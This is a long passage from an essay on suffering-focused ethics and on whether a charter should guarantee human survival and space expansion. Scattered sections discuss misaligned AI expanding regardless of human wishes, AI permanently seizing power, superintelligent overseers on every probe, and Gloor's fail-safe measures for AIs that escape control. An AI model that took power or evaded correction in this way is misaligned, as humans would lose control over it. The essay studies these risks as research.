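A temporary or limited arrangement could also become permanent. A government sure of keeping power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He adds that a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms could lead to much more extensive lock-in, so even a short, modest charter might lock in more than its drafters intended.

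All of this is conjecture, and it depends on engineers giving the AGI the right goal. If they gave it a slightly mistaken understanding of the charter, the backups would preserve the mistake too. This is a reason to doubt that a permanent clause would do what its drafters wanted, but not that it would last.

An expansion guarantee might not need an enforcer. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi suggest that whoever holds a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to aim across light years, and the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first settlers could then keep their stars indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy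 output. A right to expand that lasted just ten years could therefore have permanent results if people used it. Repealing a survival guarantee is different, because humanity would still exist immediately afterward.

### Why survival is not the only thing that lasts

Some people prioritize survival above everything else because they expect the effects of other choices to fade over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi disagree, and think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about the future's value to be resolved this century, mostly by events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

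*Beyond Existential Risk* contains a formula that separates the two kinds of effect. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If an action changes P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the gain is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. In MacAskill and Assadi's authoritarian world government example, P rises from 0.99 to 1 but K falls from 100 to 95, so the gain is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4. Someone who follows Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would count only the gain of 1 and miss the loss of 5. The formula treats a catastrophe as worth zero, which fits painless extinction much better than a galaxy full of misery. A suffering-focused person would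 need to add a term for how bad the catastrophe is.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. One reason to think so is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.

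Another reason is that value may have an upper limit. Perhaps a free and happy society of a hundred billion people is nearly as good as a future can be, so most futures where humanity survives would come close to the limit. But MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness is also limited, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia around one star is close to the best possible future, while the worst future fills every reachable system with agony, then the worst is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst future would then make the expected value of human survival negative.

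They present this as a problem for people who defend Maxipok by saying that value has a limit. The calculation leaves out whoever might replace humanity, and nobody can estimate a probability as small as 1 in 10²². But the calculation still shows that someone can object to guaranteed survival without giving one person's pain more weight than another's equal joy. They need only believe that extra happy people eventually add almost nothing, while extra miserable people always make things worse.

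### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

The option value argument is a reason to want humanity to survive even if we are unsure whether its future will be good. Later generations who know more can still decide not to expand, but nobody can reverse extinction. In the version Tomasik describes, they might also discover that they should expand, because doing so would let them reduce suffering in some way nobody has yet imagined.

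Suppose, with invented numbers, that expansion is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If people had to commit to expanding now, the expected value would be zero. If their successors could find out the true value first, and would expand only if it was 100, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, those successors would need better values than people have today, or a better understanding of what expansion would involve, and they would have to reject expansion despite strong economic incentives to settle space. They would also have to stop every group from leaving, since a single group could begin the expansion that everyone else had rejected. A little progress would not help, because successors who fell short of these requirements would expand anyway.

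Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that the argument fails where it is most needed. People good enough to give up expansion for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well, while most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would expand anyway. In the invented example, suppose that those in charge would expand in nine out of ten bad cases. The expected value would then be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 5, a tenth of what it was. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model, where they were 90 per cent confident that the future's value lay between −0.9 and 0.9, option value was 0.07.

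### Would the successors choose well?

Tomasik expects even ordinary, well-meaning future humans to do the wrong thing much of the time, because their usual impulse is to promote life and consciousness. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes a similar point about machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Nobody else would be reassured if the machines paused to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. The commenter suggests that humans could also reflect at length and still accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or support harsh retribution.

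The comparison is unfair to successors who change their minds because they have learned something. A suffering-focused person who doubts these successors' values can still trust them to know more about which beings suffer and how to prevent that suffering. But if the disagreement is purely about values, a person confident that suffering comes first has little to gain from leaving the decision to people who think otherwise.

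The same post also quotes DiGiovanni's warning that if people settle space before they have reflected together for long enough, the distances between civilisations could severely reduce their ability to cooperate against s-risks. He adds that AI systems might also cause s-risks if they permanently took power from humans. In both cases intelligent life would survive, but no one would be able to use the option.

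Gloor, whom the post also quotes, objects that people who rely on the simple version of the argument would act on suffering-focused values only when thoughtful altruists are already in control, which is when those values are least needed. He thinks most expected suffering comes from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return. But he accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, because descendants will know more about the world and might find that failing to act would allow more suffering than people now suppose. He thinks the argument becomes highly relevant for someone who gives a reasonably large probability to views on which creating a very good future is the top priority.

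### A right to expand uses up the option

Even at its strongest, the option value argument supports only keeping humanity alive for now. All the benefit in the invented example came from the successors' ability to refuse expansion after learning that it would be bad. If the charter gave everyone an irrevocable right to settle space, and somebody used it in the bad case, the expected value would fall back to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0.

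A supporter of the right might answer that it forces nobody to leave, so future people could all choose to stay, though every one of them would have to make that choice. If 100 groups were able to leave, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaving despite the evidence, the probability that all stayed would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

A permanent ban on expansion would also remove options, including the chance to help beings already suffering elsewhere. The option value argument therefore favours rules that later generations can reconsider. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. He also warns that a country that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could gain perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun, and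 could then outgrow every rival without fighting. MacAskill and Assadi likewise suggest a temporary ban on settlement and clauses that require fresh approval of major treaties. Both hope for a vast and excellent future, which shows that people can oppose an immediate, permanent right to expand without giving suffering special weight.

### When a revocable promise would fail

Extinction is irreversible too, so a supporter of survival can use the same reasoning to argue against a guarantee that people can repeal. A government willing to risk everyone's life could repeal the guarantee first. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of abandoning it, the chance that at least one of the next hundred generations would do so is about 63 per cent.

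However, even if people abandoned the promise, humanity would die out only if someone killed everyone or everyone stopped having children. A law against mass killing already covers the first case, and it protects people directly. A permanent survival guarantee mainly adds an enforcer strong enough to stop a murderous government that had seized control of the law. That could be valuable, but the same enforcer would also have to prevent voluntary extinction, even under a regime so cruel that everyone living under it wanted the species to end.

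If humans died out, other civilisations might still take their place. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, the chance of another species eventually rebuilding civilisation on Earth would be more than 50 per cent. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances were 50 per cent and independent, the chance that neither happened would be 25 per cent. Extinction would certainly end humanity's influence over what happens. A suffering-focused person who expects the replacements to be worse than humans has a strong reason to protect that influence, but not to protect it forever regardless of how humans use it.

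### What a permanent mistake would cost

The same objection applies to a permanent ban on severe suffering. Whoever wrote the ban would have to decide what counts as suffering and who can suffer, and they could get either wrong, even though supporters might think this is the one rule that could never turn out to be a mistake.

| Permanent rule | How it could prove mistaken | What people could no longer do |
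|---|---|---|
| Survival guarantee | Life becomes terrible, or enforcing the rule requires tyranny | Let humanity end, even if everyone agreed |
| Expansion guarantee | Settlement multiplies suffering and nobody finds a safe way to do it | Stop further settlement |
| Suffering ban | Its authors misunderstood what suffering is or which beings feel it | Correct the definition |

For someone worried about suffering, a mistake about expansion would probably be the worst, because the harm could grow with every star that people settled. A mistaken survival guarantee would do less damage if humanity stayed on Earth, unless people used the Sun's energy to run vast numbers of digital minds. A classical utilitarian who expects a happy future would worry more about a suffering ban so strict that it prevented most of that happiness.

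A ban could be too narrow. As late as the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors thought babies hardly felt pain. If an earlier generation had written that belief into an unchangeable law, the law would have left out some of those who most needed it. A ban written today might also leave out digital minds. It would still protect the beings it covered, but people might expand into space more boldly because they believed they had solved the problem.

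The ban could instead be too broad. An enforcer that treated every numerical penalty in a computer program as pain might forbid much harmless computing. One that took the duty not to permit severe suffering literally might forbid having children, since no parent can be sure that a child will never suffer severely. The ban would then cause human extinction, even if the people who wrote it had wanted humanity to survive.

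A wrong theory of suffering could also keep the people responsible for preventing suffering from noticing it. If inspectors used complaints as their test, a company could pass by designing minds that never complained. MacAskill expects that a future dictator could create subjects who sincerely endorsed the regime, so even their sincere approval would not prove that they were not suffering. He also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who start without fixed moral views. If people designed their children to accept the official theory of suffering, there might be nobody left to notice its errors.

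Allowing later generations to revise the ban would avoid these dangers, but it would also let cruel or careless successors repeal it. The same problem weakens the option value argument, because a ban matters most when the people in charge want to repeal it. Suppose that even a flawed permanent ban would prevent 100 units of harm under bad successors, who would otherwise repeal it. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious flaw, which would cause 100 units of harm that good successors could have avoided by correcting it. Permanence is then the better choice only if the chance of bad successors is above one in three, the point at which it would prevent about 33 units of harm on average and cause about 33. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone who distrusts future people enough to reject the option value argument has a reason to want the ban to be hard to repeal, even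 at some risk of preserving a mistake.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for a good position from which to choose, without fixing the final result. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" to mean a halfway stage in which society is already heading towards one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know their destination but can see that they should climb to higher ground. He thinks utopian plans have a bad record, and that Popper's method of solving urgent problems one at a time gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

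His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. It should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. In an earlier description, quoted in *Why Viatopia is Important*, he also says that many moral points of view can flourish there. Protecting humanity from extinction for the time being fits well with such a society, but an irrevocable right to expand would fit badly because its first users could close off many futures for everyone else.

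MacAskill's list does not include suffering. He wants society to steer away from dystopias, but he does not say whether a rich galaxy in which 1 per cent of lives were constant misery would count as a dystopia or as a near-best future. "Catastrophic risk" may or may not include s-risks. He also leaves open how much suffering the intermediate society may contain. That society could last for centuries, and factory farms could keep running while people debated their values, a debate the animals could not join.

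The omission need not mean indifference. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote parts of the essay series that viatopia comes from, said in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or not worth considering. MacAskill wants the basic structures of viatopia to be hard to overturn, so even a society that keeps its options open has to make some things hard to change. He does not say whether protection from severe suffering should be one of them.

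## Which guarantees could suffering-focused ethicists accept?

Besides keeping or deleting the clause, the charter's drafters could promise less, attach conditions, or protect sentient beings from severe suffering without promising that humanity will survive. The table compares six designs. Some include a suffering ban, which is an enforced prohibition on creating or permitting severe suffering in any being.

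| Design | Absolute negative utilitarianism | Lexical view | Lexical threshold view | Negative-leaning view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and expansion, unconditionally | No | No | Only if nobody would suffer beyond the threshold | Only if k is below 100 |
| Protection of living people only | Yes, as a practical rule | Yes, as a practical rule | Yes, as a practical rule | Yes, as a practical rule |
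| Survival, but no settlement beyond the solar system | No | No | Only if suffering there stays below the threshold | Only if k is below 100, and expansion would then be better |
| No irreversible expansion until safeguards work | Yes, preferably forever | Yes, until safeguards are perfect | Yes, until suffering beyond the threshold is practically impossible | Yes, if waiting makes expansion safe enough to be worth the delay |
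| Survival and expansion on condition of a suffering ban | Indifferent at best | Only if the ban stops all suffering and cannot fail | Only if the ban cannot fail, or very small chances do not count | Only if the chance of failure is below 100 ÷ k |
| A suffering ban alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it costs too much happiness |

The answers are inferences from the definitions of the views and from the example with three futures, where expansion brings 1,000,000 units of happiness and 10,000 of suffering, and nobody replaces humanity if it dies out. They are not positions that people who hold these views have published.

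Some of the designs have advocates. Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* defends suspending irreversible expansion. Protecting living people fits Knutsson's view that an involuntary extinction is roughly as bad as any other mass death of the same size. Conditional expansion resembles a bargain that Tomasik recommends, in which suffering-focused people let others settle space in return for stronger safeguards. The solar-system limit and the stand-alone ban are variations added for comparison.

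The table lists protection of living people as only "a practical rule" because it is justified by the terror and grief that real mass killings cause, and Smart's ruler would cause neither. Anyone who accepts a moral constraint against killing can support the protection without reservation.

The solar-system limit gets little support, although it looks like a natural compromise. With the example's original figures, survival on Earth never ranks first on a negative-leaning view, and the limit would still allow vast numbers of digital minds around the Sun. The limit mainly suits someone with a threshold view who trusts people to prevent the worst suffering nearby but not around other stars.

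People with any of the four views could sign a charter that protected living people, banned severe suffering and suspended irreversible expansion. They would disagree only when somebody proposed ending the suspension. The charter would not guarantee survival, but humanity would probably survive under it for a long time unless a disaster struck or everyone stopped having children.

### How reliable would the ban have to be?

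Let p be the chance that the ban fails. If it removes all suffering when it works and leaves the original 10,000 units when it fails, the expected score of expansion is

1,000,000 − k × p × 10,000.

Extinction scores zero, so expansion is better whenever p, the chance of failure, is below 100 ÷ k. Someone who sets k at 200 would accept expansion if p were below 0.5. At k = 1,000, p would have to be below 0.1.

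Even a perfectly effective ban on severe suffering would leave some mild suffering, such as headaches and disappointments. The last column of the next table assumes 1,000 units of it remain.

| k | Highest acceptable chance of failure if a working ban stops all suffering | Highest acceptable chance if it leaves 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | None |

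In the bottom row, even a ban that never failed would only make expansion as good as extinction. This result depends on counting a unit of suffering from a headache as much as a unit from agony. Someone who gave the most weight per unit to extreme suffering would be much less concerned about the suffering that remained under the ban.

A ban might also do harm by making people overconfident. If settlers trusted it and created far more minds than they otherwise would, a failure might leave 100,000 units of suffering instead of 10,000. The acceptable chance of failure at k = 200 would then fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

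People with an absolute or lexical view would reject any chance of failure if extinction left space empty, but they might accept some chance if something would replace humanity. Suppose extinction would leave a 30 per cent chance that others settle space and cause 10,000 units of suffering. Extinction then leads to 3,000 units on average. Human expansion under the ban leads to less suffering whenever p is below 0.3, provided that the human settlers keep the others out.

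Even without that possibility, an absolute negative utilitarian might accept a guarantee. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that people who think only reducing bad things matters still have strong practical reasons to compromise with others.

On threshold views, it also matters how the failures are distributed. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere at once, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody suffers severely. If 1,000 settlements each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the expected amount of suffering is the same, but the chance that at least one settlement fails is about 99.996 per cent. Someone who thinks that a single tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness could hardly accept expansion with that risk. Mogensen allows a weaker conclusion, that only some larger number of tortured lives can never be outweighed. On that view, a few failures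 could be acceptable.

### When could a suspension end?

Peppiatt wants people to demonstrate that their safeguards work before they take irreversible steps, so a charter based on that argument would have to define a demonstration. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, discusses a similar question: when should a policy of preventing the creation of digital minds come to an end? It describes four kinds of exit condition, which drafters could combine:

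- **Risk:** the danger of large-scale digital suffering, or of some other disaster, has become suitably low.
- **Technology:** people have, for example, tools that reliably monitor how a digital mind is faring.
- **Knowledge:** experts largely agree on which systems have minds and what is good or bad for them.
- **Society:** institutions protect digital minds' basic interests, or a democratic majority supports a change.

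The essay doesn't choose among them, but it says the conditions should perhaps be stricter if the step would be hard to reverse, which suggests that settling other stars needs the strictest conditions. It also warns that a condition can be unobjectionable in theory but useless in practice if nobody can state it concretely.

A record of successful trials would be fairly concrete evidence that a ban works. If a ban failed in 10 per cent of settlements, the chance that it would hold in 29 settlements in a row would be just under 5 per cent. So 29 successful trials within the solar system would be reasonable evidence that the failure rate was below 10 per cent, the level that someone with k at 1,000 requires. Equally strong evidence that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 trials.

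But settlers may behave better if they expect an inspection next month than if they will never be inspected, and inspectors can overlook a breach. The trials would also create beings who would suffer if the safeguards failed, so it would make sense to start with very few beings.

### What should a breach cancel?

A charter that promises survival and expansion "on condition of a suffering ban" leaves unclear what happens if someone breaks the ban. If the rulers of one settlement tortured a million digital people, the charter, read literally, would stop guaranteeing humanity's survival, and billions of people who had nothing to do with the crime would lose its protection.

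Ending the guarantee would not free the victims, and if humanity then died out elsewhere, there would be fewer people to rescue them. The threat to end it would also be hard to believe, because no decent government would let its own citizens die out in response to a crime somewhere else. A cruel ruler could ignore the threat, and someone who hated humanity might break the ban on purpose to trigger it.

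Drafters could make the threat believable by having an automatic system carry it out, but a false alarm could then be as deadly as a real breach. Knutsson also suggests that ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats plausibly make s-risks more likely, so a charter that threatened humanity with extinction could work against the aim of reducing suffering.

It would be better to attach the condition to expansion and the creation of new minds. Knutsson regards the ability to create vast numbers of beings as a basic risk factor for astronomical suffering. If the number of beings is fixed, their lives might still be long and horrible, but there is a limit to how many can suffer. If the condition were breached, no new ships could leave and no new minds could be created, but everyone already alive would keep their protection. This fits with the suggestion in the essay on digital minds that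 people who regret allowing such minds could stop creating more and continue to protect those that exist.

Aviation authorities do something similar when they ground every aircraft of one type after a crash. They do this because the same fault might bring down another plane, not to punish the other airlines. The threat to stop new launches is also credible, because carrying it out only requires refusing permission.

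Being able to stop early could make expansion much less risky. Suppose settlement happens in ten equal waves, and a faulty ban fails in the first wave, early enough for people to cancel the other nine. The failure would produce 1,000 units of suffering instead of 10,000, and 100,000 units of happiness instead of 1,000,000. At k = 1,000, this outcome scores 100,000 − 1,000,000 = −900,000, while success scores 1,000,000, so expansion is worth trying if the chance of failure is below about 0.53. Without the option to stop, the limit would be 0.1.

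The rule would give anyone hoping to launch a ship a reason to hide breaches. To weaken that incentive, the charter could suspend launches only for the settlement responsible and any others using the same technology, and impose a longer suspension for concealing a breach than for reporting one. It would also need a duty to help the victims, since cancelling future launches would not help people already in torment.

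The drafters could apply the condition only to expansion and leave survival unconditional. People who hold the absolute or lexical view would still find this unacceptable. But someone who sets k at 200 would give up little by agreeing to it, because in the example survival on Earth scores −1,000 and expansion without a working ban scores −1,000,000. They would give up more if people who stayed near the Sun created enormous digital populations, so the condition has to cover new minds as well as new settlements.

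### How severe, and who counts?

Any ban needs a threshold for how bad suffering must be before the law applies. In *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, a review of Ord's essay, B. Contestabile points out that people differ in how much suffering they can bear and in what can make up for it. Some Holocaust survivors fell into deep depression, while others found new meaning in recording what had happened. A threshold based on whether happiness can compensate the victim would therefore differ from person to person. Contestabile allows that people could declare some level of negative welfare to be the limit for trade-offs between individuals, but notes that it is often impossible to survey people who are suffering severely.

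Laws usually avoid this problem by naming forbidden acts. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Basic Rights for AIs* suggests modeling protection for artificial minds on Article 5 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. An AI system could have this protection without the right to vote or own property, just as laws against cruelty protect animals that are not legal persons. Such a rule would be narrow, but a court could apply it without measuring anyone's pain on a scale.

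A rule against torture mainly covers deliberate harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also describes suffering caused unintentionally by the pursuit of large goals, and suffering from natural processes in which nobody intervenes. To cover unintended suffering, the charter would need rules about how people design and use minds. Tomasik gives two examples of rules that would fit: not creating simulations or subroutines that suffer, and not spreading wildlife. The wildlife rule would prevent new natural suffering, but it would not help animals already living in the wild.

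A strict duty not to "permit" severe suffering would require people to stop every predator and cure every painful disease at once. A more workable rule would forbid people to create severe suffering deliberately or recklessly, and require them to relieve it where they can do so without causing something worse. It would also have to allow surgery and ordinary parenthood. A dishonest government could use words such as "recklessly" to excuse itself, but a rule without them would soon be impossible to obey.

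The hardest cases are artificial systems that may or may not feel anything. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, from the same blog as the essay on exit conditions, suggests testing for markers that make a system more likely to deserve moral concern. Possible markers include having a body, learning continually, and certain kinds of feedback between the system's internal processes. A developer could deploy a system with few markers immediately. A system with more markers would need further tests, and if the probability that it deserves moral concern were above some threshold, the developer would need a licence. The licence might require the developer to let the system end an interaction, keep a copy of it instead of deleting it, and interview it about its welfare.

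The essay offers these measures as alternatives to a complete ban on creating digital minds. They would make such minds rarer, because some companies would choose designs without the markers to avoid the delay. The essay argues that this might be only a small loss where another design can do the same job. Similarly, a builder can use slower-setting cement without delaying a skyscraper if the work is already waiting on the city inspector. Licences alone are less suitable as a ban on suffering, because they regulate systems that might be able to suffer but do not forbid making them suffer. A charter could combine licences with a rule against cruelty.

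### Finding suffering in a machine

Developers would have a reason to cheat, and the essay warns that they might exploit loopholes in the markers' definitions or make the markers harder to detect, so that a mind capable of suffering passes as a tool.

The Center for Reducing Suffering mentions welfare assessments like those the AI company Anthropic has carried out, and possibly audits of how companies train their systems. It also suggests restricting experiments that could plausibly cause suffering. Research on whether machines can feel would have to follow similar rules, since testing whether a system can suffer might make it suffer.

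Inspectors who overlooked only one suffering program in a million would still miss a million of them in a civilisation that had a trillion. One response is to reverse the burden of proof, so that people may build advanced systems only if inspectors understand them well enough to tell how they are faring. This assumes that someone can discover which physical processes produce feelings, and a supporter of expansion might reasonably ask how long that will take.

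### Enforcement between the stars

If a settlement 100 light years away broke the ban, help from Earth could not arrive for at least 200 years, so an enforcer would have to travel with the settlers and prevent violations. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses one such proposal, taken from a supplement to a scenario called *AI 2040*. Every spacecraft sent to settle another star would carry a superintelligent AI overseer, which would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize others' resources.

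That overseer would protect property, and enforcing a ban on suffering would be harder than that. A starship launch is difficult to hide, but a tormented digital mind might occupy a small part of an ordinary-looking computer. To find such minds, an overseer would need access to practically every machine in the settlement.

An overseer that protected only property could even make suffering worse. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) considers what might happen if the creators of the first superintelligent AI gave everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens inside it. Some owners might enjoy seeing others hurt. An overseer that protected each owner's borders would also keep out anyone who came to rescue the victims. A suffering-focused person should therefore refuse an expansion guarantee that includes complete sovereignty for each settlement.

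An enforcer that could search every computer could also spy on every citizen. Contestabile reports that philosophers who recognise the totalitarian potential of negative utilitarianism add human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world. A charter could limit its enforcer in the same way, authorising it to stop a forbidden process and free the victims, but not to kill people or censor debate. The ban on suffering would have to apply to the enforcer too, so it could not punish offenders by making them suffer.

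With digital minds, the enforcer could often act reversibly. It could pause a suspicious program, save a copy and wait for a court to decide. If the enforcer had made a mistake, the court could restart the program, and the mind would have lost only time. This is a partial safeguard, since a corrupt enforcer could pause its critics and keep their cases from ever reaching a court.

If every ship carried a copy of the same overseer, any error in it would probably occur everywhere. Different overseers would be less likely to share an error, but more likely to leave at least one settlement unprotected. Someone with a negative-leaning view would be indifferent between the two arrangements if the expected suffering were equal, but someone who thinks one tortured life is too many would prefer identical overseers, because they offer a much better chance that nobody suffers severely. However, if the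 error were a desire for power, identical overseers could produce the same tyranny in every settlement.

### Planning for an AI that goes wrong

An AI that enforced the charter might not do what its makers intended. Ten years ago, Gloor argued that people who want to prevent suffering should plan for such failures. To be sure of a flourishing future almost free of suffering, the right people would have to build the first superintelligent AI, describe good values, and find a way to give them to the AI. They might also have to solve theoretical problems about how it should make decisions. Some failures would cause far more suffering than others, and avoiding the worst may be easier than getting everything right.

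Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it makes an AI cause less suffering than it otherwise would after people lose control of it. The measures depend on how control fails:

- **Near misses.** The builders aim for good values and make a mistake. They could reduce the danger by comparing the ways of giving an AI values, asking how bad the result would be if each failed at its weakest point, and working first on the one least likely to end terribly. They could also install a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main goal fails a safety test.
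- **Uncontrolled AI.** The builders take few precautions because they do not expect their system to become powerful. Gloor suggests giving researchers "dummy goals" for early experiments. These would be easy to program and useful for measuring progress, but would lead to a fairly harmless result if the system suddenly became far more capable than anyone expected.

Neither measure would help much if the builders kept control but had bad values, such as a wish to punish members of another religion. In that case Gloor recommends spreading concern for all sentient beings and supporting the AI projects with the best values or the most cooperative approach.

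Backup goals are difficult to use because people with different values would have to agree on the safety test, and the backup would have to take over at the right time. Gloor's own analysis also suggests that a modest goal might cause more suffering than an insatiable one. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have a use for nearly all its resources, so it might devote only a small share to research and simulations that could contain suffering minds. An AI that only wanted to protect one paperclip would have almost everything left over for research and defence. Gloor adds, however, that an AI with a modest goal might be easier to compromise with. A good backup goal would presumably have to limit how many resources the AI uses as well as what it is trying to achieve.

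Gloor called these proposals preliminary, and he wrote before large language models became the leading kind of AI, so his examples of risky designs may not fit current systems. His general approach doesn't depend on those examples. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* builds on that approach and discusses measures to limit the damage if people fail to align advanced AI with human values.

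A charter could use the same approach. If the enforcer's definition of suffering failed a test, or the enforcer lost contact with everyone entitled to correct it, it could stop launching ships and creating minds but continue to protect existing minds. A false alarm would then delay expansion without killing anyone. But this default would not help beings who were already suffering if the faulty definition excluded them.

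Gloor also suggests that an AI that valued happiness, but cooperated with people who want to reduce suffering, might prevent most of the suffering caused by its expansion while giving up perhaps 15 per cent or less of the happiness it would otherwise create. The figure is only a rough illustration. If a ban reduced happiness in the three-futures example by 15 per cent, from 1,000,000 units to 850,000, the acceptable chance of failure at k = 200 would fall from 0.5 to 0.425. The loss of happiness would matter much less than whether the ban worked.

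### What existing lists of principles promise

Neither of two published lists of principles for a world with advanced AI guarantees human survival or allows humans to settle space. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) endorse the spirit of principles that would keep humans in control of AI and prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The preamble criticises people who want to replace humanity, but the declaration doesn't say that humanity must last forever, and it doesn't mention suffering.

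Some of its principles would still affect how much suffering there is. Under one, AI development must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future, which would count against an irrevocable right to expand. Another forbids AI systems designed to replicate themselves, which would rule out AI-controlled probes that build copies of themselves at each new star.

The declaration also opposes legal personhood for AI and says that nobody should design AI systems that deserve it. If every developer obeyed, there would be fewer digital minds that could suffer, but the declaration does not protect minds created by a developer who disobeys. The Center for Reducing Suffering proposes a basic right against cruelty, which would protect these minds without making them legal persons.

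*Human Dignity*, a post on the blog Strange Cities, reviews a draft manifesto with twelve principles. At a workshop in May 2025, David Dalrymple proposed a simple set of protected rights, and the reviewer later had the AI model Claude write much of the manifesto. The principles protect people's bodies, minds and traditional liberties, and promise everyone enough resources to flourish. The draft mentions suffering once, in a principle about health that includes access to technologies that "alleviate preventable suffering". It covers only humans, but states that this limit does not rest on a claim of superiority over all possible minds.

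This is close to protecting living people only. The reviewer thinks such minimum rights could take very few resources to uphold, and likes that they leave what to do with the universe to later and hopefully wiser people. The reviewer also notes that the draft includes no right to have children, and wonders whether the authors left it out because unlimited population growth would eventually leave too few resources to keep the other promises. Without such a right, the draft doesn't clearly guarantee another generation. It does protect freedom of movement, which someone might later interpret as a right to leave for another star.

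A suffering-focused reader could accept nearly all of the draft, but would probably want a principle that protects animals and digital minds from severe suffering. That addition could conflict with the draft's principle of cognitive privacy, which forbids inferring a person's mental states in detail without their informed consent. If digital people had the same right, inspectors could not examine a mind that refused, and a torturer could force a victim to refuse. The drafters would need an exception for inspections limited to severe suffering, and a way to stop inspectors from looking for anything else.

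## Would supporters of survival and expansion agree to such terms?

A charter that restricts expansion would need signatures from people who want humanity to settle the galaxy, and many of them may expect that to happen without a charter. Whether they would sign depends on what they would gain and how much they already care about preventing severe suffering.

### Trading across moral disagreement

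Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria worries about farm animals and Paul worries about global poverty. Victoria starts giving 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul becomes a vegetarian. Both think the arrangement makes the world better, even though they still disagree.

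Even direct opponents can agree to redirect money they would have spent against each other. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, and both would prefer that the $2,000 went to Oxfam. The swap can still make sense if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two donations together at only $500 to their own cause, and would want the swap if a dollar to Oxfam did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Tomasik suggests that supporters and opponents of space colonisation could likewise cancel their opposing funding and pay for a project they both want.

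Each side will compare a proposed trade with what would happen if nobody traded, which Ord calls the default. So the same charter could be a good deal for supporters of expansion who fear losing a political fight and a bad one for those sure of winning.

### Tomasik's offer

Although Tomasik thinks expansion would probably increase suffering, he wants suffering-focused people to bargain for safeguards instead of fighting it. He expects that someone will keep developing the technology unless governments take extreme measures, and that whoever does will eventually hold most of the world's power. Fighting these people offers a tiny chance of complete victory, while a deal offers a much better chance of preventing a fair amount of the suffering. A deal is also better if expansion would in fact reduce suffering, which Tomasik thinks is roughly 30 per cent likely, because blocking it would then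 make matters worse.

Tomasik compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by fighting whatever the other side does, although both would do better if neither fought. When the game is repeated, fighting becomes less attractive because the other side can retaliate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of the repeated game, and the most successful strategies were "nice", meaning they never stopped cooperating first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should not be the first to fight either, but that if supporters of expansion ignore their concerns, suffering reducers should stop cooperating until the supporters take notice.

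Tomasik also worries about reputation. A few violent activists can discredit a whole movement, and he doesn't want people to hear "suffering reducer" as an insult. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent suffering, so suffering reducers start with goodwill that they could lose by running a hostile campaign. He says he at first resisted cooperation when Carl Shulman argued for it, but later decided that Shulman was right.

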